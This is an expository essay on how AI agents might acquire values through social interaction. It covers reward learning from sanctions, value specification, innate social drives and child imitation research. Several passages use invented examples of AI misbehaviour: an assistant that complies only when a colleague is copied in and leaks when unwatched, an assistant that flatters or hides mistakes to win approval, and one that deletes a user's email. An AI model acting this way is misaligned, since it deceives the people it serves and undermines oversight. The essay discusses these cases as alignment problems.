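# How artificial agents might acquire values through social interaction

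## What it means for an agent to acquire values socially

An artificial agent is a computer program that acts with some independence, for example by booking travel, writing and running code, or answering a firm's email. Any such program has to favour some outcomes over others. Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, assumes that a developer sets those preferences in advance. An older and less developed idea is that an agent could acquire values roughly as people do, by living among others, copying them, and receiving their approval or disapproval.

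Two office assistants illustrate the difference between being given a value and acquiring one socially. Before the first starts work, its developer gives it a rule against sharing confidential documents outside the team. The second starts without the rule, and in its first week it sends a draft contract to a supplier who asked for it. One colleague replies curtly and another stops copying it on messages. A few days later, a third thanks it for checking before it forwards something similar. After some months, both assistants decline when a supplier asks for a contract, and an observer that day couldn't tell them apart. But their reluctance has different origins, which may matter after the colleagues leave or when someone asks for a kind of document that is new to both assistants.

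### Values, norms and conventions

A value is a lasting disposition to favour some actions or outcomes for their own sake, and it guides choices even when nobody is watching. This last condition is the hardest to meet. If the second assistant withholds contracts only when a colleague is copied in, it has learned something about its colleagues but does not yet value confidentiality.

A norm is a group's shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, which members back with sanctions. A sanction is any act of approval or disapproval in response to someone's behaviour, from a word of thanks to a dismissal. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, by the philosophers Westra and Andrews, defines a normative regularity as a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community. Other members maintain the pattern by responding in ways that make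 conforming worthwhile. Someone who jumps a queue, for example, can expect a reaction. Most people also open doors with their right hand, but that pattern is a mere regularity because nobody minds when someone uses the left. Because the definition is based on visible behaviour and doesn't assume any particular psychology, it is useful for artificial agents, whose workings may be quite unlike a person's.

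A convention is one of several equally workable ways of doing something, which people follow because others do. For example, an office may date its files year-first, though day-first would work as well if everyone used it. Conventions can hold with hardly any sanctions, since people who break them mostly make trouble for themselves. Confidentiality is different because an assistant may gain by leaking a contract, for instance by pleasing the supplier and closing the request, so something has to counter that incentive.

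An agent internalises a norm when it first follows the norm for external reasons and later comes to follow it for its own sake. Several of the theories that Westra and Andrews review define full internalisation as being motivated to follow a norm independently of what one gains or loses by it. Westra and Andrews accept that internalisation happens but deny that it is part of what makes something a norm, since members of a group may conform for many different reasons. So if a group of agents settles on a norm in an experiment, this does not show that any of them holds the corresponding value.

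### How a reaction can teach

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The learner finds itself in a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which is higher the better things went by some chosen measure. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation, and training shifts the policy towards actions that have brought high reward. One simple method keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and corrects it after every try:

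new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (reward − old estimate)

where *a*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the learner revises.

Suppose the second assistant earns 1 point for satisfying a supplier's request and 0 for declining. Working alone, it learns to estimate sharing at 1 and declining at 0, so it shares. If it then works among colleagues whose disapproval subtracts 3 points, sharing brings 1 − 3 = −2. With *a* = 0.1, the estimate for sharing falls from 1 to 0.7, then to 0.43, 0.19 and −0.03. After four rebukes, the estimate for sharing is lower than the estimate for declining, so the assistant starts to decline. Social reward is the part of a learner's reward that comes from other agents' reactions, and here it is −3. Somebody had to build the assistant to register a curt reply as a loss, which is one form of the objection that upbringing needs machinery already in place.

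Whether this assistant now has a value depends on details that the arithmetic leaves out. If it takes into account whether a colleague is copied in, it keeps one estimate for watched requests and another for unwatched ones. The estimate for unwatched requests is still 1, so the assistant will share as soon as it is alone. If it doesn't take this into account, it declines whether or not a colleague is copied in. It keeps declining even after the last colleague has left, because it no longer tries sharing and so never finds out that the penalty is gone. From the outside, this looks just like a value. A learner that still occasionally tried actions at random, as reinforcement learners commonly do in training, would soon find out that the penalty was gone.

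Westra and Andrews give a human case of the same mechanism. Someone who stands still on an escalator where others walk gets jostled, dislikes it and starts walking. This requires only a memory of which actions turned out well, not an idea of a rule or any thought about other people's minds. They also describe a more demanding route, in which a person breaks an unknown norm by accident, notices her companions' displeasure and infers that the norm exists. The assistant could therefore learn two different things from the same rebuke. It may just assign a lower value to sending contracts to suppliers, as in the first route, or it may infer a norm that whatever the team treats as private stays inside the team, which would also cover the salary list.

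So far we have assumed that the agent's colleagues don't change. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn from reward in a shared environment, and each is part of the others' environment. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls a system's behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of the components and nobody could deduce it from any one of them. An office staffed entirely by learning agents could produce emergent norms. An agent in that office rebukes a leak because it has been rewarded for doing so before. If rebuking stops being rewarded, agents will do it less, and the norm may disappear without anyone having decided to drop it. Because such norms arise from interaction, testing each agent alone would be a poor way to find out what the office forbids.

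### Specification, and why it also involves learning

Specification means fixing an agent's values in advance with a reward function, a rule or a written description. The best-documented current example is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values underlying the October 2026 version as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models now need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address.

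A chain of command underlies the values and ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a small set of hard rules binds everyone, while users and developers can override a larger set of defaults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy basically unchanged. He also noted a rule similar to the first assistant's, that the model should not give away private information when it draws on a user's history. In his reading, the Spec remains a set of principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue. Both are specification in the sense used above, because the developer writes down what the model should care about.

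Writing a sentence into a document does not change a neural network. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says its primary audience is human. Training has to produce the behaviour, and OpenAI lists several ways training can fall short. It may lag behind a revision of the text or inadvertently teach something that contradicts it, and it cannot cover every case. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. The first assistant, for instance, might have learned to refuse whenever the word "confidential" appears, and would then hand over a contract that lacked the word.

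In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models followed an earlier version of the Spec. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 of its clauses and had another model grade each reply from 1 to 7, counting only a 6 or a 7 as compliance. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute levels too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance and some of the policies are newer than the older models. In October, OpenAI again conceded that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

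Both assistants learn, but the content of their values comes from different sources. Someone at the first assistant's developer decided that contracts stay inside the team, and training either instilled that decision or failed to. The second assistant got the content of its value from its colleagues' reactions, and would have learned to share contracts if those colleagues had been more willing to share them. A value is socially acquired when its content comes from the agent's interactions with others in this way.

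People can pass on such a value through words as well as frowns. Westra and Andrews list direct instruction, such as a parent prompting a child to say thank you, first among the ways people pick up norms. A colleague who tells the assistant "we don't send those out" is socializing it, even though she states a rule. The boundary between specifying values and teaching them socially is also blurry on the developer's side. According to Newsroom America, the October Spec includes following relevant social and professional norms under the heading of care. OpenAI specifies that the model should defer to these norms, but the surrounding community supplies much of their content.

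### The idea of bringing a machine up

The proposal to educate a machine is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Turing was asking whether machines can think, and the passage is about producing an adult mind in general. The proposal was applied to conduct only later.

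*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) sorts the ways of building a moral machine into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. According to *Moral Machines*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Wallach and Allen's later book on the subject, top-down approaches program ethical theories directly into robots, while bottom-up ones use artificial evolution or machine learning. In a passage that Skills4Good AI's *Teaching Morality to AI Machines* reproduces, Wallach and Allen describe a bottom-up designer as creating an environment in which an agent explores courses of action and earns rewards for praiseworthy behaviour. They name childhood development as one model. A bottom-up approach is not social if the designer alone decides what counts as praiseworthy and writes that into the reward, because the content of the value is still the designer's and the agent has only reached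 it by practice.

More recent work in machine ethics proposes that an agent estimate how appropriate an action is from the reactions of the people around it, including unspoken signs of displeasure, so that no one would need to draw up a complete list of values. One worry is that an agent guided by disapproval will also pick up those people's foolish or unjust habits. Designers of multi-agent systems can similarly prescribe norms, let them emerge from interaction, or prescribe a few and let the rest emerge. People disagree about how far training language models on human text and human ratings already amounts to an upbringing.

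*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) argues most explicitly for preferring experience to a fixed formula. Its agents repeatedly choose between an action that completes a task and one that respects a rule of conduct. One kind of agent scores the two actions using fixed weights and converts the difference into a probability of breaking the rule. If the task scores 1 for each unit it is worth and the rule always scores 5, then under the standard logistic formula the agent breaks the rule less than 2% of the time when the task is worth 1, half the time when it is worth 5, and more than 99% of the time when it is worth 10. An assistant that decides this way will probably break a rule of discretion for a sufficiently valuable contract, even if no human has ever approved of that trade.

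The alternative agent counts how often the environment has rewarded each action in each kind of situation, and chooses actions in proportion to those counts. When humans supply the rewards, Brennan and colleagues call the process socialization. They prove that with enough experience, the agent's choices converge on the tradeoffs that the humans reward, so if people never reward breaking the rule, the chance that the agent breaks it goes to zero.

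This is an objection to weighted rewards more than to specification in general. A flat prohibition also holds when the stakes are high. Brennan and colleagues see a place for prohibitions where a single violation would be ruinous, though a mistaken prohibition cannot correct itself. They also acknowledge that a badly designed or manipulated environment can socialise an agent towards bad conduct just as effectively.

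### Stability, idiosyncrasy and inspectability as measurements

Values acquired this way might last longer than specified ones, vary more from group to group, or be harder to inspect. Testing each possibility requires a measure that applies to both assistants.

The stability of a value is how much contrary experience it takes to reverse it. If the tally-keeping agent starts with one imaginary case on each side and then goes through 40 episodes in which colleagues reward discretion, it withholds documents with probability 41/42, or about 98%. If it then moves to a setting that rewards only finished tasks, 40 contrary episodes bring it back to even odds. An agent that had gone through 80 episodes of rewarded discretion would need 80 contrary ones. But after only 20 contrary episodes, the first agent already leaks documents about a third of the time (21/62), well before its disposition reverses.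 A fair test therefore has to record the violations along the way as well as the turning point, and it has to put the assistant with the written rule through the same contrary training.

Idiosyncrasy is how far outcomes differ between groups that started alike. One could place copies of the same assistant in ten similar offices and, after a year, ask in each office whether a contractor may see the contract. Ten matching answers would mean low idiosyncrasy, while a five-five split would mean that small early accidents had determined the answers. The offices must start alike because the method is meant to make assistants adapt to different colleagues. The comparison should also include copies trained on the same written rule, since chance affects training too.

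Inspectability is how well an outsider can predict the agent's choices in new situations. It resembles legibility, one of OpenAI's success criteria for the Spec, which means that people can form accurate expectations of the model's behaviour and can point to text when it surprises them. Pointing to text is possible only where a text exists, but predictability can be scored for any agent by giving outsiders whatever record exists, asking them to predict its choices in new cases and counting how many they get right. Guo and Wolfe's figures suggest a rough baseline for specified values. A reader who predicted compliance every time would have been right on 72% to 89% of their prompts, depending on the model.

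For a socially raised agent, the record would consist mainly of past behaviour and past sanctions, but a prohibition that nobody breaks leaves no sanctions to observe. Westra and Andrews suggest comparing otherwise similar communities. For example, if left-handed people are fairly common in one and rare in another, the second may well forbid the use of the left hand, even if no visitor has ever seen a child punished for it.

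## What a learner needs before upbringing can work

The second assistant learned from curt replies only because a programmer had made them count as a penalty. Without that line of code, a year in the office would have taught it at most to predict when people would frown. So anyone who wants to bring up a machine has to specify what must be built into it before its upbringing starts.

### The detached lever

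Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) that a learner must already contain a great deal before upbringing can work. The name comes from a science fiction plot he had heard about second-hand. A starship captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pries out its control lever, and carries it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. The plot is absurd because a lever does nothing without the machinery behind it.

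Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake about upbringing. They can see what parents say and do, but not the brain mechanisms that respond to it. They also notice parenting because it varies between families and from hour to hour. The mechanisms are always present in nearly every child, so hardly anyone thinks to count them as a cause.

He then borrows a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows it, because it must also sense cold and link that sense to fur growth. Someone who puts the animal in a cold room and watches the fur appear may think the cold alone caused it. Yudkowsky compares becoming nice in response to kind parents to growing fur in response to cold. Being raised by loving parents would not change the goals of an AI that wants only paperclips. He concludes that programming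 an AI to be nice unconditionally would be easier than programming one that becomes nice if people raise it well, and that anyone who can't do the first certainly can't do the second.

The learner's own machinery also shapes what it learns. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of half-formed languages turn it into a creole, a language with a full grammar, so some of the structure must come from the children. Yudkowsky expects culture to work similarly, so that humans raised among aliens would probably end up with a culture much more human than the one the aliens tried to teach them. By the same reasoning, an artificial agent with unfamiliar machinery could be raised kindly and still develop values that its parents would not recognise.

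### How much structure the argument requires

It is hard to dispute that a learner needs some structure before upbringing can work. As Yudkowsky points out, a fish can't be raised as a Mormon. The fur comparison is less useful than it seems for judging how much structure is needed. It compares a fixed response with the same response plus a trigger, so the version with the trigger is bound to be more complex. But upbringing has to supply content that differs from place to place. Suppose an office has 200 rules about who may see what. Building them in takes 200 entries, and the office next door needs another 200. A learner that registers disapproval and revises its estimates can use the same short program in both. Building values in is simpler only if they have a short description, and people disagree about whether niceness has one.

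The claim that nobody can build a learner for something they couldn't program directly is also too strong as a general rule. One of Yudkowsky's own examples of a detached lever is the word "apple" in a database, with nothing behind it that could recognise an apple from a new angle. Nobody has written satisfactory rules for recognising apples, but engineers train neural networks to do it from labelled photographs. They must provide a network, a measure of error and a procedure for reducing that error, none of which is specific to apples.

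Values may be harder to learn than apples, though. A general learner can learn what kindness is, and how people treat those who lack it, because this knowledge helps it predict what will happen. But better predictions don't make it want to be kind. The paperclip AI would presumably become an expert on kindness and use its expertise to get more paperclips. The argument is therefore most convincing about motivation: something in the learner has to make other people's feelings or reactions matter to it before it has experienced any. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI must get certain information from its environment, but he thinks the hard part is designing how it responds to that information.

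Defenders of upbringing need not believe in a blank slate. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that AI systems may need something like caregivers, and the AI researcher Scott Viteri has argued that nurture matters more than nature in AI. The case for upbringing is strong. Nobody has managed to write out human values in full, yet ordinary parents pass them on tolerably well to children who will face situations the parents never imagined. They do it partly by responding to what a child has just done, and nobody can write those responses in advance. People who raise a wolf or a chimpanzee at home often regret it because the animals have appetites and fears that evolved for another kind of life. An artificial learner has no such past to overcome, and a language model may even absorb a substitute for human drives from human text.

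This is a good answer to the example of the wolf, but a learner with no rival appetites may still lack the right ones. If the designers choose the learner's rewards, they have already settled much of what was left to upbringing. Children are the only learners known to take on the values of human communities reliably, so it would help to know what they bring to their upbringing.

### What children bring with them

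Psychologists and philosophers have argued about this for some twenty years. Sripada and Stich set out the nativist position in 2006: people learn the content of norms from those around them but inherit mental machinery that evolved specifically to handle norms. Others, including Chudek and Henrich in 2011, have developed similar views. In Sripada and Stich's model, an acquisition mechanism detects cues that a norm exists, infers what the norm requires and stores the result. An execution mechanism then produces motives to comply with the stored norms and to punish violators.

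In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2024) groups the nativists' evidence under four headings. Every known culture has norms. Norms matter a great deal because they govern food, sex and status. Children grasp them early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish an unfair division between two other people. And people often comply with norms when they have nothing to gain, for instance by tipping in a restaurant they will never visit again or giving more than they need to in an anonymous, one-off experimental game.

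The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, adds a reason why evolution might have favoured such machinery. In a small band of hunter-gatherers, everybody knew the norms and enforced them through gossip, lost reputation and, at worst, exile. Someone who complied only out of calculation would have broken the norms more often when tempted, and others would probably have sensed the insincerity. People who valued the norms for their own sake would therefore have had an advantage.

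Heyes accepts most of these observations but doubts that they point to special machinery. Societies that face similar problems with the same general mental abilities could each have developed norms independently. Reading is important too, and nobody thinks that people evolved an organ for it. Early competence would be evidence of special machinery only if children showed it before they had enough information to learn it, and their surroundings seem to be rich in information. Adults teach infants to share, and they constantly reveal their attitudes through tone of voice and casual remarks. Ordinary reward learning can also lead people to comply when they have nothing to gain, once the feeling of doing the approved thing has accompanied smiles often enough.

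She also cites evidence that counts more directly against the nativists. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group commonly listened to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, saying things like "that's not allowed". A mechanism dedicated to norms ought to distinguish what is required from what is usual. In other experiments, adults rated faces or pieces of music and then learned whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the same reward system in the brain as food or money, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment.

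None of this settles the matter. A specialised mechanism for spotting norms could feed its results into a general reward system and produce much the same brain activity as in those experiments. Carruthers even considers the habit of treating common behaviour as right to be one of humanity's evolved adaptations for culture, since what most people do in a long-established culture usually works. Heyes can reply that a bias affecting everything people learn from each other is hardly a specialised mechanism for norms. She presents her account as a framework for testing the two views against each other and does not claim to have shown that it is correct.

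Heyes's account relies most on learning, but even she thinks that humans inherit a "starter kit": larger general capacities for learning and memory, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a greater sensitivity to social rewards, such as smiles, than other primates have. Conversation then builds the ability to reason explicitly about what people ought to do, much as schooling builds literacy. Heyes disputes that children also inherit something like Sripada and Stich's norm processor, which would be much harder to build. For someone designing a machine, the starter kit she accepts matters more than this dispute.

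Carruthers describes another candidate, in which people's beliefs about how good something is change how good it feels. Wine tastes better to people who think it is expensive, and patients who expect a pill to relieve their pain often feel less pain. In one experiment, telling children that one made-up group was good and another bad shifted their automatic attitudes, whereas repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant and unpleasant things did not. Carruthers suggests that children acquire norms in the same way, by first coming to believe that doing something would be bad, which then makes doing it feel bad. He is unsure whether this mechanism counts as nativist or empiricist, because it works on food and music as much as on morals.

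This design is attractively simple because it only requires the learner's beliefs about what is good to influence its rewards. But a machine built this way would pick up its community's bad values along with the good ones, as would an agent guided by disapproval. Carruthers points out that human communities have sustained norms as harmful as child sacrifice.

### Innate drives plus experience

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, accepts Yudkowsky's point about machinery and has spent several years trying to work out what that machinery is. He studies "brain-like" AI, a hypothetical future kind that would learn by methods similar to the brain's. He divides the brain into a large part that learns everything from scratch during life and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose workings genes determine. The smaller part contains the innate drives,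 sources of reward that a learner has before any experience, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. In an AI, programmers would write the equivalent.

His proposal is to identify the drives behind human sympathy and morality, leave out the nastier ones, install the rest in an AI and then give it suitable life experience. The drives would not contain any particular value. As he explains in *Social drives 1* (2025), a desire forms when a concept is active in the mind just before a reward arrives, and the thing it represents comes to seem good. The desire lasts only if it continues to predict reward. The designers would not have chosen the AI's values one by one, so their confidence would rest on understanding how it acquired them.

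The two most important drives are Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure a learner feels when a friend or someone they admire seems pleased, and the displeasure they feel when that person seems to suffer. Approval Reward is the pleasure or displeasure a learner feels when such a person seems to feel good or bad about them. Just imagining these situations can trigger either reward, which is why people can care about a friend who is far away.

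Sympathy Reward produces the wish to relieve suffering, but on its own it ignores what the sufferer wants. Byrnes notes that it gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, or to put that person in a machine that feeds them pleasant illusions against their will. He fears that a very powerful AI with Sympathy Reward and no countervailing drive would keep everyone in a drugged bliss. Approval Reward discourages such treatment because people resent it. It also leads people to help others, seek credit, follow the norms of those they admire and, indirectly, feel pride. On its own, however, it also leads them to sugar-coat bad news and hide their mistakes.

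The drives could correct each other. In an invented example, suppose the second assistant's reward is *s* times a colleague's pleasure plus *a* times her feeling about the assistant, where *s* and *a* are the strengths of the two drives. Deleting an upsetting email before she reads it would spare her 5 points of misery but cause 4 points of resentment toward the assistant. With sympathy alone, the assistant deletes the email. Once the other drive is added, it leaves the email in place only if 4*a* is greater than 5*s*, which means *a* must be more than 1.25 times *s*.

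Then she asks what it thinks of a weak draft. Honest criticism lowers her goodwill toward the assistant by 2 points but leaves her 3 points happier in the end, while flattery raises her goodwill by 2 points and leaves her 3 points unhappier. With approval alone, it flatters her. It is honest only if 3*s* − 2*a* is greater than 2*a* − 3*s*, so *a* must be less than 1.5 times *s*. Only values of *a* between 1.25 and 1.5 times *s* get both cases right, and with slightly different numbers no value would. Byrnes regards the right balance in a real system as an open question.

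Neither drive includes stored norms or a mechanism for detecting them. If Byrnes is right, people follow norms in large part because they want certain people to think well of them. This view is closer to Heyes's starter kit than to Sripada and Stich's model. But the drives he proposes involve more than a general liking for smiles, because they respond to what another person seems to feel.

### How a reward could depend on someone else's feelings

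That requirement creates a difficult engineering problem. Suppose a colleague called Ana is upset. The learner has a concept of Ana being upset, but it built that concept during its own life, as one unlabelled pattern among an enormous number. Genes cannot refer to the concept, because they were fixed before it existed, so it is unclear how an inborn circuit could respond to it. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect internal symbols to what they stand for. Byrnes offers a hypothetical solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

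The learner starts with crude inborn detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking. When one of them fires, it switches on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". A simple learning system then learns which thoughts usually come just before the signal, and after that the thoughts alone can switch it on. Fear of spiders works the same way, which is why people become nervous when they hear there is a spider behind them. So thinking of someone can switch on the signal even when that person is in another building.

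Another learning system, which can be called the feelings predictor, trains whenever the learner attends to its own body. It learns which concepts go with the learner actually feeling pleasure or displeasure. What it learns sounds trivial, for instance that the concept of being upset goes with being upset.

The two systems work together when the learner turns to Ana. The person signal comes on, and for a fraction of a second the brain stops attending to its own bodily sensations, so any concept of a feeling that is active then is probably about Ana. If she looks upset, the concept of being upset is active, and the feelings predictor outputs "displeasure", as it would if the learner were upset. Because the person signal is on, the reward circuit treats the displeasure as hers. The predictor must not learn during these moments. Otherwise it would learn that Ana can be upset without the learner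 feeling bodily displeasure, and it would stop responding to her.

Two further quantities determine how the learner feels about Ana's displeasure. The first places her on a scale from friend to enemy, which determines whether her displeasure is unpleasant or gratifying. The second is a brief surge of arousal when the learner notices her, which makes the reaction stronger when she seems important.

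Byrnes thinks this circuit produces Approval Reward with no extra parts. It fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact or calls out, which is usually when that person is thinking about the learner. The feelings it picks up are therefore mostly about the learner, so the learner comes to want people to feel good about it. Someone whose circuit fires more often while watching people who are attending to something else would end up with more compassion and less desire for approval. If Byrnes is right, the values a learner acquires depend on its type of contact with people as well as its drives. An office assistant that meets people only when they write to it might become eager to please without becoming very sympathetic.

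All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes is sure of the division between the learning and the inborn parts of the brain, and of the detectors and simple predictors. He is fairly confident about the method of reading other people's feelings, but he calls the specific circuit for compassion and spite speculative and oversimplified at best. He doesn't know where in the brain to find the cells that would separate friend from enemy. Experiments have shown that rats free trapped companions only if they feel friendly towards them. This fits his account, but he admits that something simpler could explain it, such as an inborn pleasure in the sounds of a contented rat.

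Programmers might not need the brain's method. If they could find the concept of another person's feelings inside a trained network, they could connect it directly to the reward, though the connection might fail as the network kept learning. The argument from the detached lever applies fairly strongly here, since much has to be in place before Ana's distress can affect the learner at all.

### Whom the drives would cover

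Even if someone did build them, these drives would benefit only those whom the circuit registers as people, as friends and as important. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists several ways sympathy fails to reach a person who is suffering. The observer may not be paying attention, may wrongly believe that the person is doing fine, or may see the person as a kind of automaton, an enemy or somebody who hardly matters.

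Worse, Sympathy Reward encourages such failures. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and it is often easier to stop the unpleasantness by looking away, or by deciding that the friend brought it on herself or that it isn't as bad as it looks, than by helping. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. He explains it partly by Approval Reward, because people enjoy thinking of themselves as someone others would admire for compassion. An AI with sympathy but little desire for approval might therefore learn to avoid finding out how people were doing.

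Concern can also extend too far. Byrnes gives the deliberately silly example of trying to improve the welfare of teddy bears. A more serious example, in his opinion, is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. Concern for insects would be another example if they can't feel anything, but Byrnes takes no position on whether they can.

Designers could remove some of these failures, for instance by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend" so that the AI never enjoyed anyone's suffering. Byrnes considers this, but suggests that an AI that never feels spite may be bad at recognising spite in others if it reads their emotions with a predictor trained on its own emotions.

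The person detectors might be harder to get right. Human ones respond to faces and voices, and they evolved when almost everything with a human face was a human. The office assistant knows the supplier only as an email address, so if its detector required a face, it would ignore the supplier's feelings. If fluent writing were enough, the detector would also count the supplier's automated ordering system as a person, and the assistant might put effort into trying to please it.

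## Copying and conformity

The easiest thing to learn from other people is what they do. The second assistant could have avoided the curt replies by copying an individual, which would have meant reading one colleague's sent mail, noticing that she never forwards contracts, and doing the same. It could also have conformed to the team by reading everyone's mail and doing what most of them do.

Copying and conformity have different effects on a group. If every newcomer to an office copies one colleague picked at random, a habit shared by 60% of the office will spread to about 60% of newcomers, so its share stays the same. If newcomers instead favour the majority's habit, the majority grows. Neither process requires anyone to approve or disapprove. People may copy an action because they think it works, want to fit in, or believe they ought to act that way, and only the last of these comes close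 to holding a value.

### Children who copy too much

Much of the evidence about these reasons comes from young children's odd habit of copying pointless actions. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first removed a bolt on top and poked a stick into the hole beneath it, which achieved nothing because a barrier blocked the way to the reward. She then opened a door at the front and pulled the reward out with the stick. Some trials used an opaque box and others a clear one, in which the barrier was visible. Horner and Whiten counted how many of each subject's stick insertions went into the useless top hole, and the medians were as follows.

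| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

In Horner and Whiten's study, the chimpanzees dropped the useless step when a clear box let them see that it was useless, and those who started with the clear box mostly left the step out with the opaque box too. The children kept it in every condition. Children in a pilot study had said they thought the game was about copying, so in the main study the experimenter told each child to do whatever seemed necessary and left the room, which means the children weren't obviously performing for anyone. Horner and Whiten suggest that children pay more attention than chimpanzees to people's actions, rather than the results, and assume that the actions are intentional.

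Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named the habit and offered a different explanation. They argue that when a child watches an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object, the child automatically treats every step as part of how the object works. This would usually be a good way to learn about tools, since the workings of most tools aren't visible.

To test this, they first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. For instance, an experimenter tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, then praised the children who said that the feather was unnecessary. He then opened an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, adding a useless step, and left the room. The children copied the useless step anyway. On one object, the odds of copying it were 147 times as high as the odds of doing it in a comparison group who had never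 seen anyone open the object. On two others, they were 22 and 5 times as high. *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* raises the objection that a transparent box may not make it obvious which steps are useless. The comparison group helps answer this, because children who worked out how to open the objects for themselves seldom performed the useless steps.

Politeness doesn't seem to explain the copying either. After announcing that the study was over and handing out a prize, the experimenter pretended to be in a hurry and asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the toys back. The children copied about as often as before on two of the three objects, and less often on the third, though still four times as often as the comparison group. In another experiment, he warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave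 it out. The warning had no detectable effect, but the group was too small to rule out a moderate one. Copying fell to the comparison level when the useless step took place on a separate object that didn't touch the one holding the toy. Lyons and colleagues take this as a sign that the children were reasoning about causes, because children with only an urge to copy would have copied that step too.

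Other findings fit this account poorly. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, children copied needless actions that they themselves rated as irrational, and older children copied more than younger ones. Adults copy useless steps even more faithfully than preschoolers, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. If this copying came from a mistake about mechanics, it should become rarer as people learn more mechanics. People also copy useless steps when nobody is teaching them. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had an actor posing as a visitor open it in a roundabout way. Most of the children and adults who saw this copied every useless step, without knowing they were in an experiment.

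Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a third view alongside the causal one, in which the child takes the demonstration to show how everyone ought to do the task, and so regards leaving out a step as a mistake. Several of these causes could operate at once, but their effects on the child would differ. A false belief about how a box works is neither a norm nor a value, and it should disappear once the child understands the box, whereas a belief about how one ought to open the box could persist.

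Children also do little to filter out bad examples when they copy. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied antisocial and prosocial models equally, and preferred the prosocial ones only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task.

### Inferring a norm from one action

Children may infer norms from very little evidence. Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello tested this in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016). Three-year-olds watched an adult do something once with unfamiliar objects. The adult did not indicate, in words or behaviour, that this was the correct way to use them. When a puppet later did something else with the objects, many of the children protested. Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists" because they infer what everybody should do from what one person did.

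A child who had merely learned a handy trick would have no reason to object to what the puppet did, so the protests suggest that the child has learned something more. But they don't show that the child values the action for its own sake. The child may only think that the puppet has misunderstood a game, as someone might correct a player who moves a bishop like a rook. Heyes would add that children could have learned to treat what is usual as required from adults who constantly correct them.

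An assistant that inferred rules from single actions would learn local norms quickly, but it would also invent many. After seeing a colleague date a file year-first once, it might start to rebuke people who put the day first. Adults correct such errors in children, but in an office staffed by similar assistants, the invented rule might persist.

### Agreeing in public

A learner may have to choose between conforming to the majority and trusting what it can see for itself. In *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children* (2011), Haun and Tomasello gave groups of four-year-olds picture books of animal families and asked each child in turn to name the animal on a page. The children thought the books were identical, but one child in each group of four had a book that sometimes showed a different animal. On those pages, that child heard three peers confidently give what looked like a wrong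 answer. Of 24 children in this position, 18 went along with the others at least once.

A second experiment with 18 groups compared the children's public and private answers. A lamp signalled whether the child should answer aloud or point silently, where only the experimenter could see. Of the 18 children tested, 12 conformed at least once when speaking and eight did when pointing. Haun and Tomasello conclude that the children changed their public answers but kept their own judgments. However, the numbers are small, and eight children still conformed in private, perhaps because they made a mistake or began to doubt what they saw.

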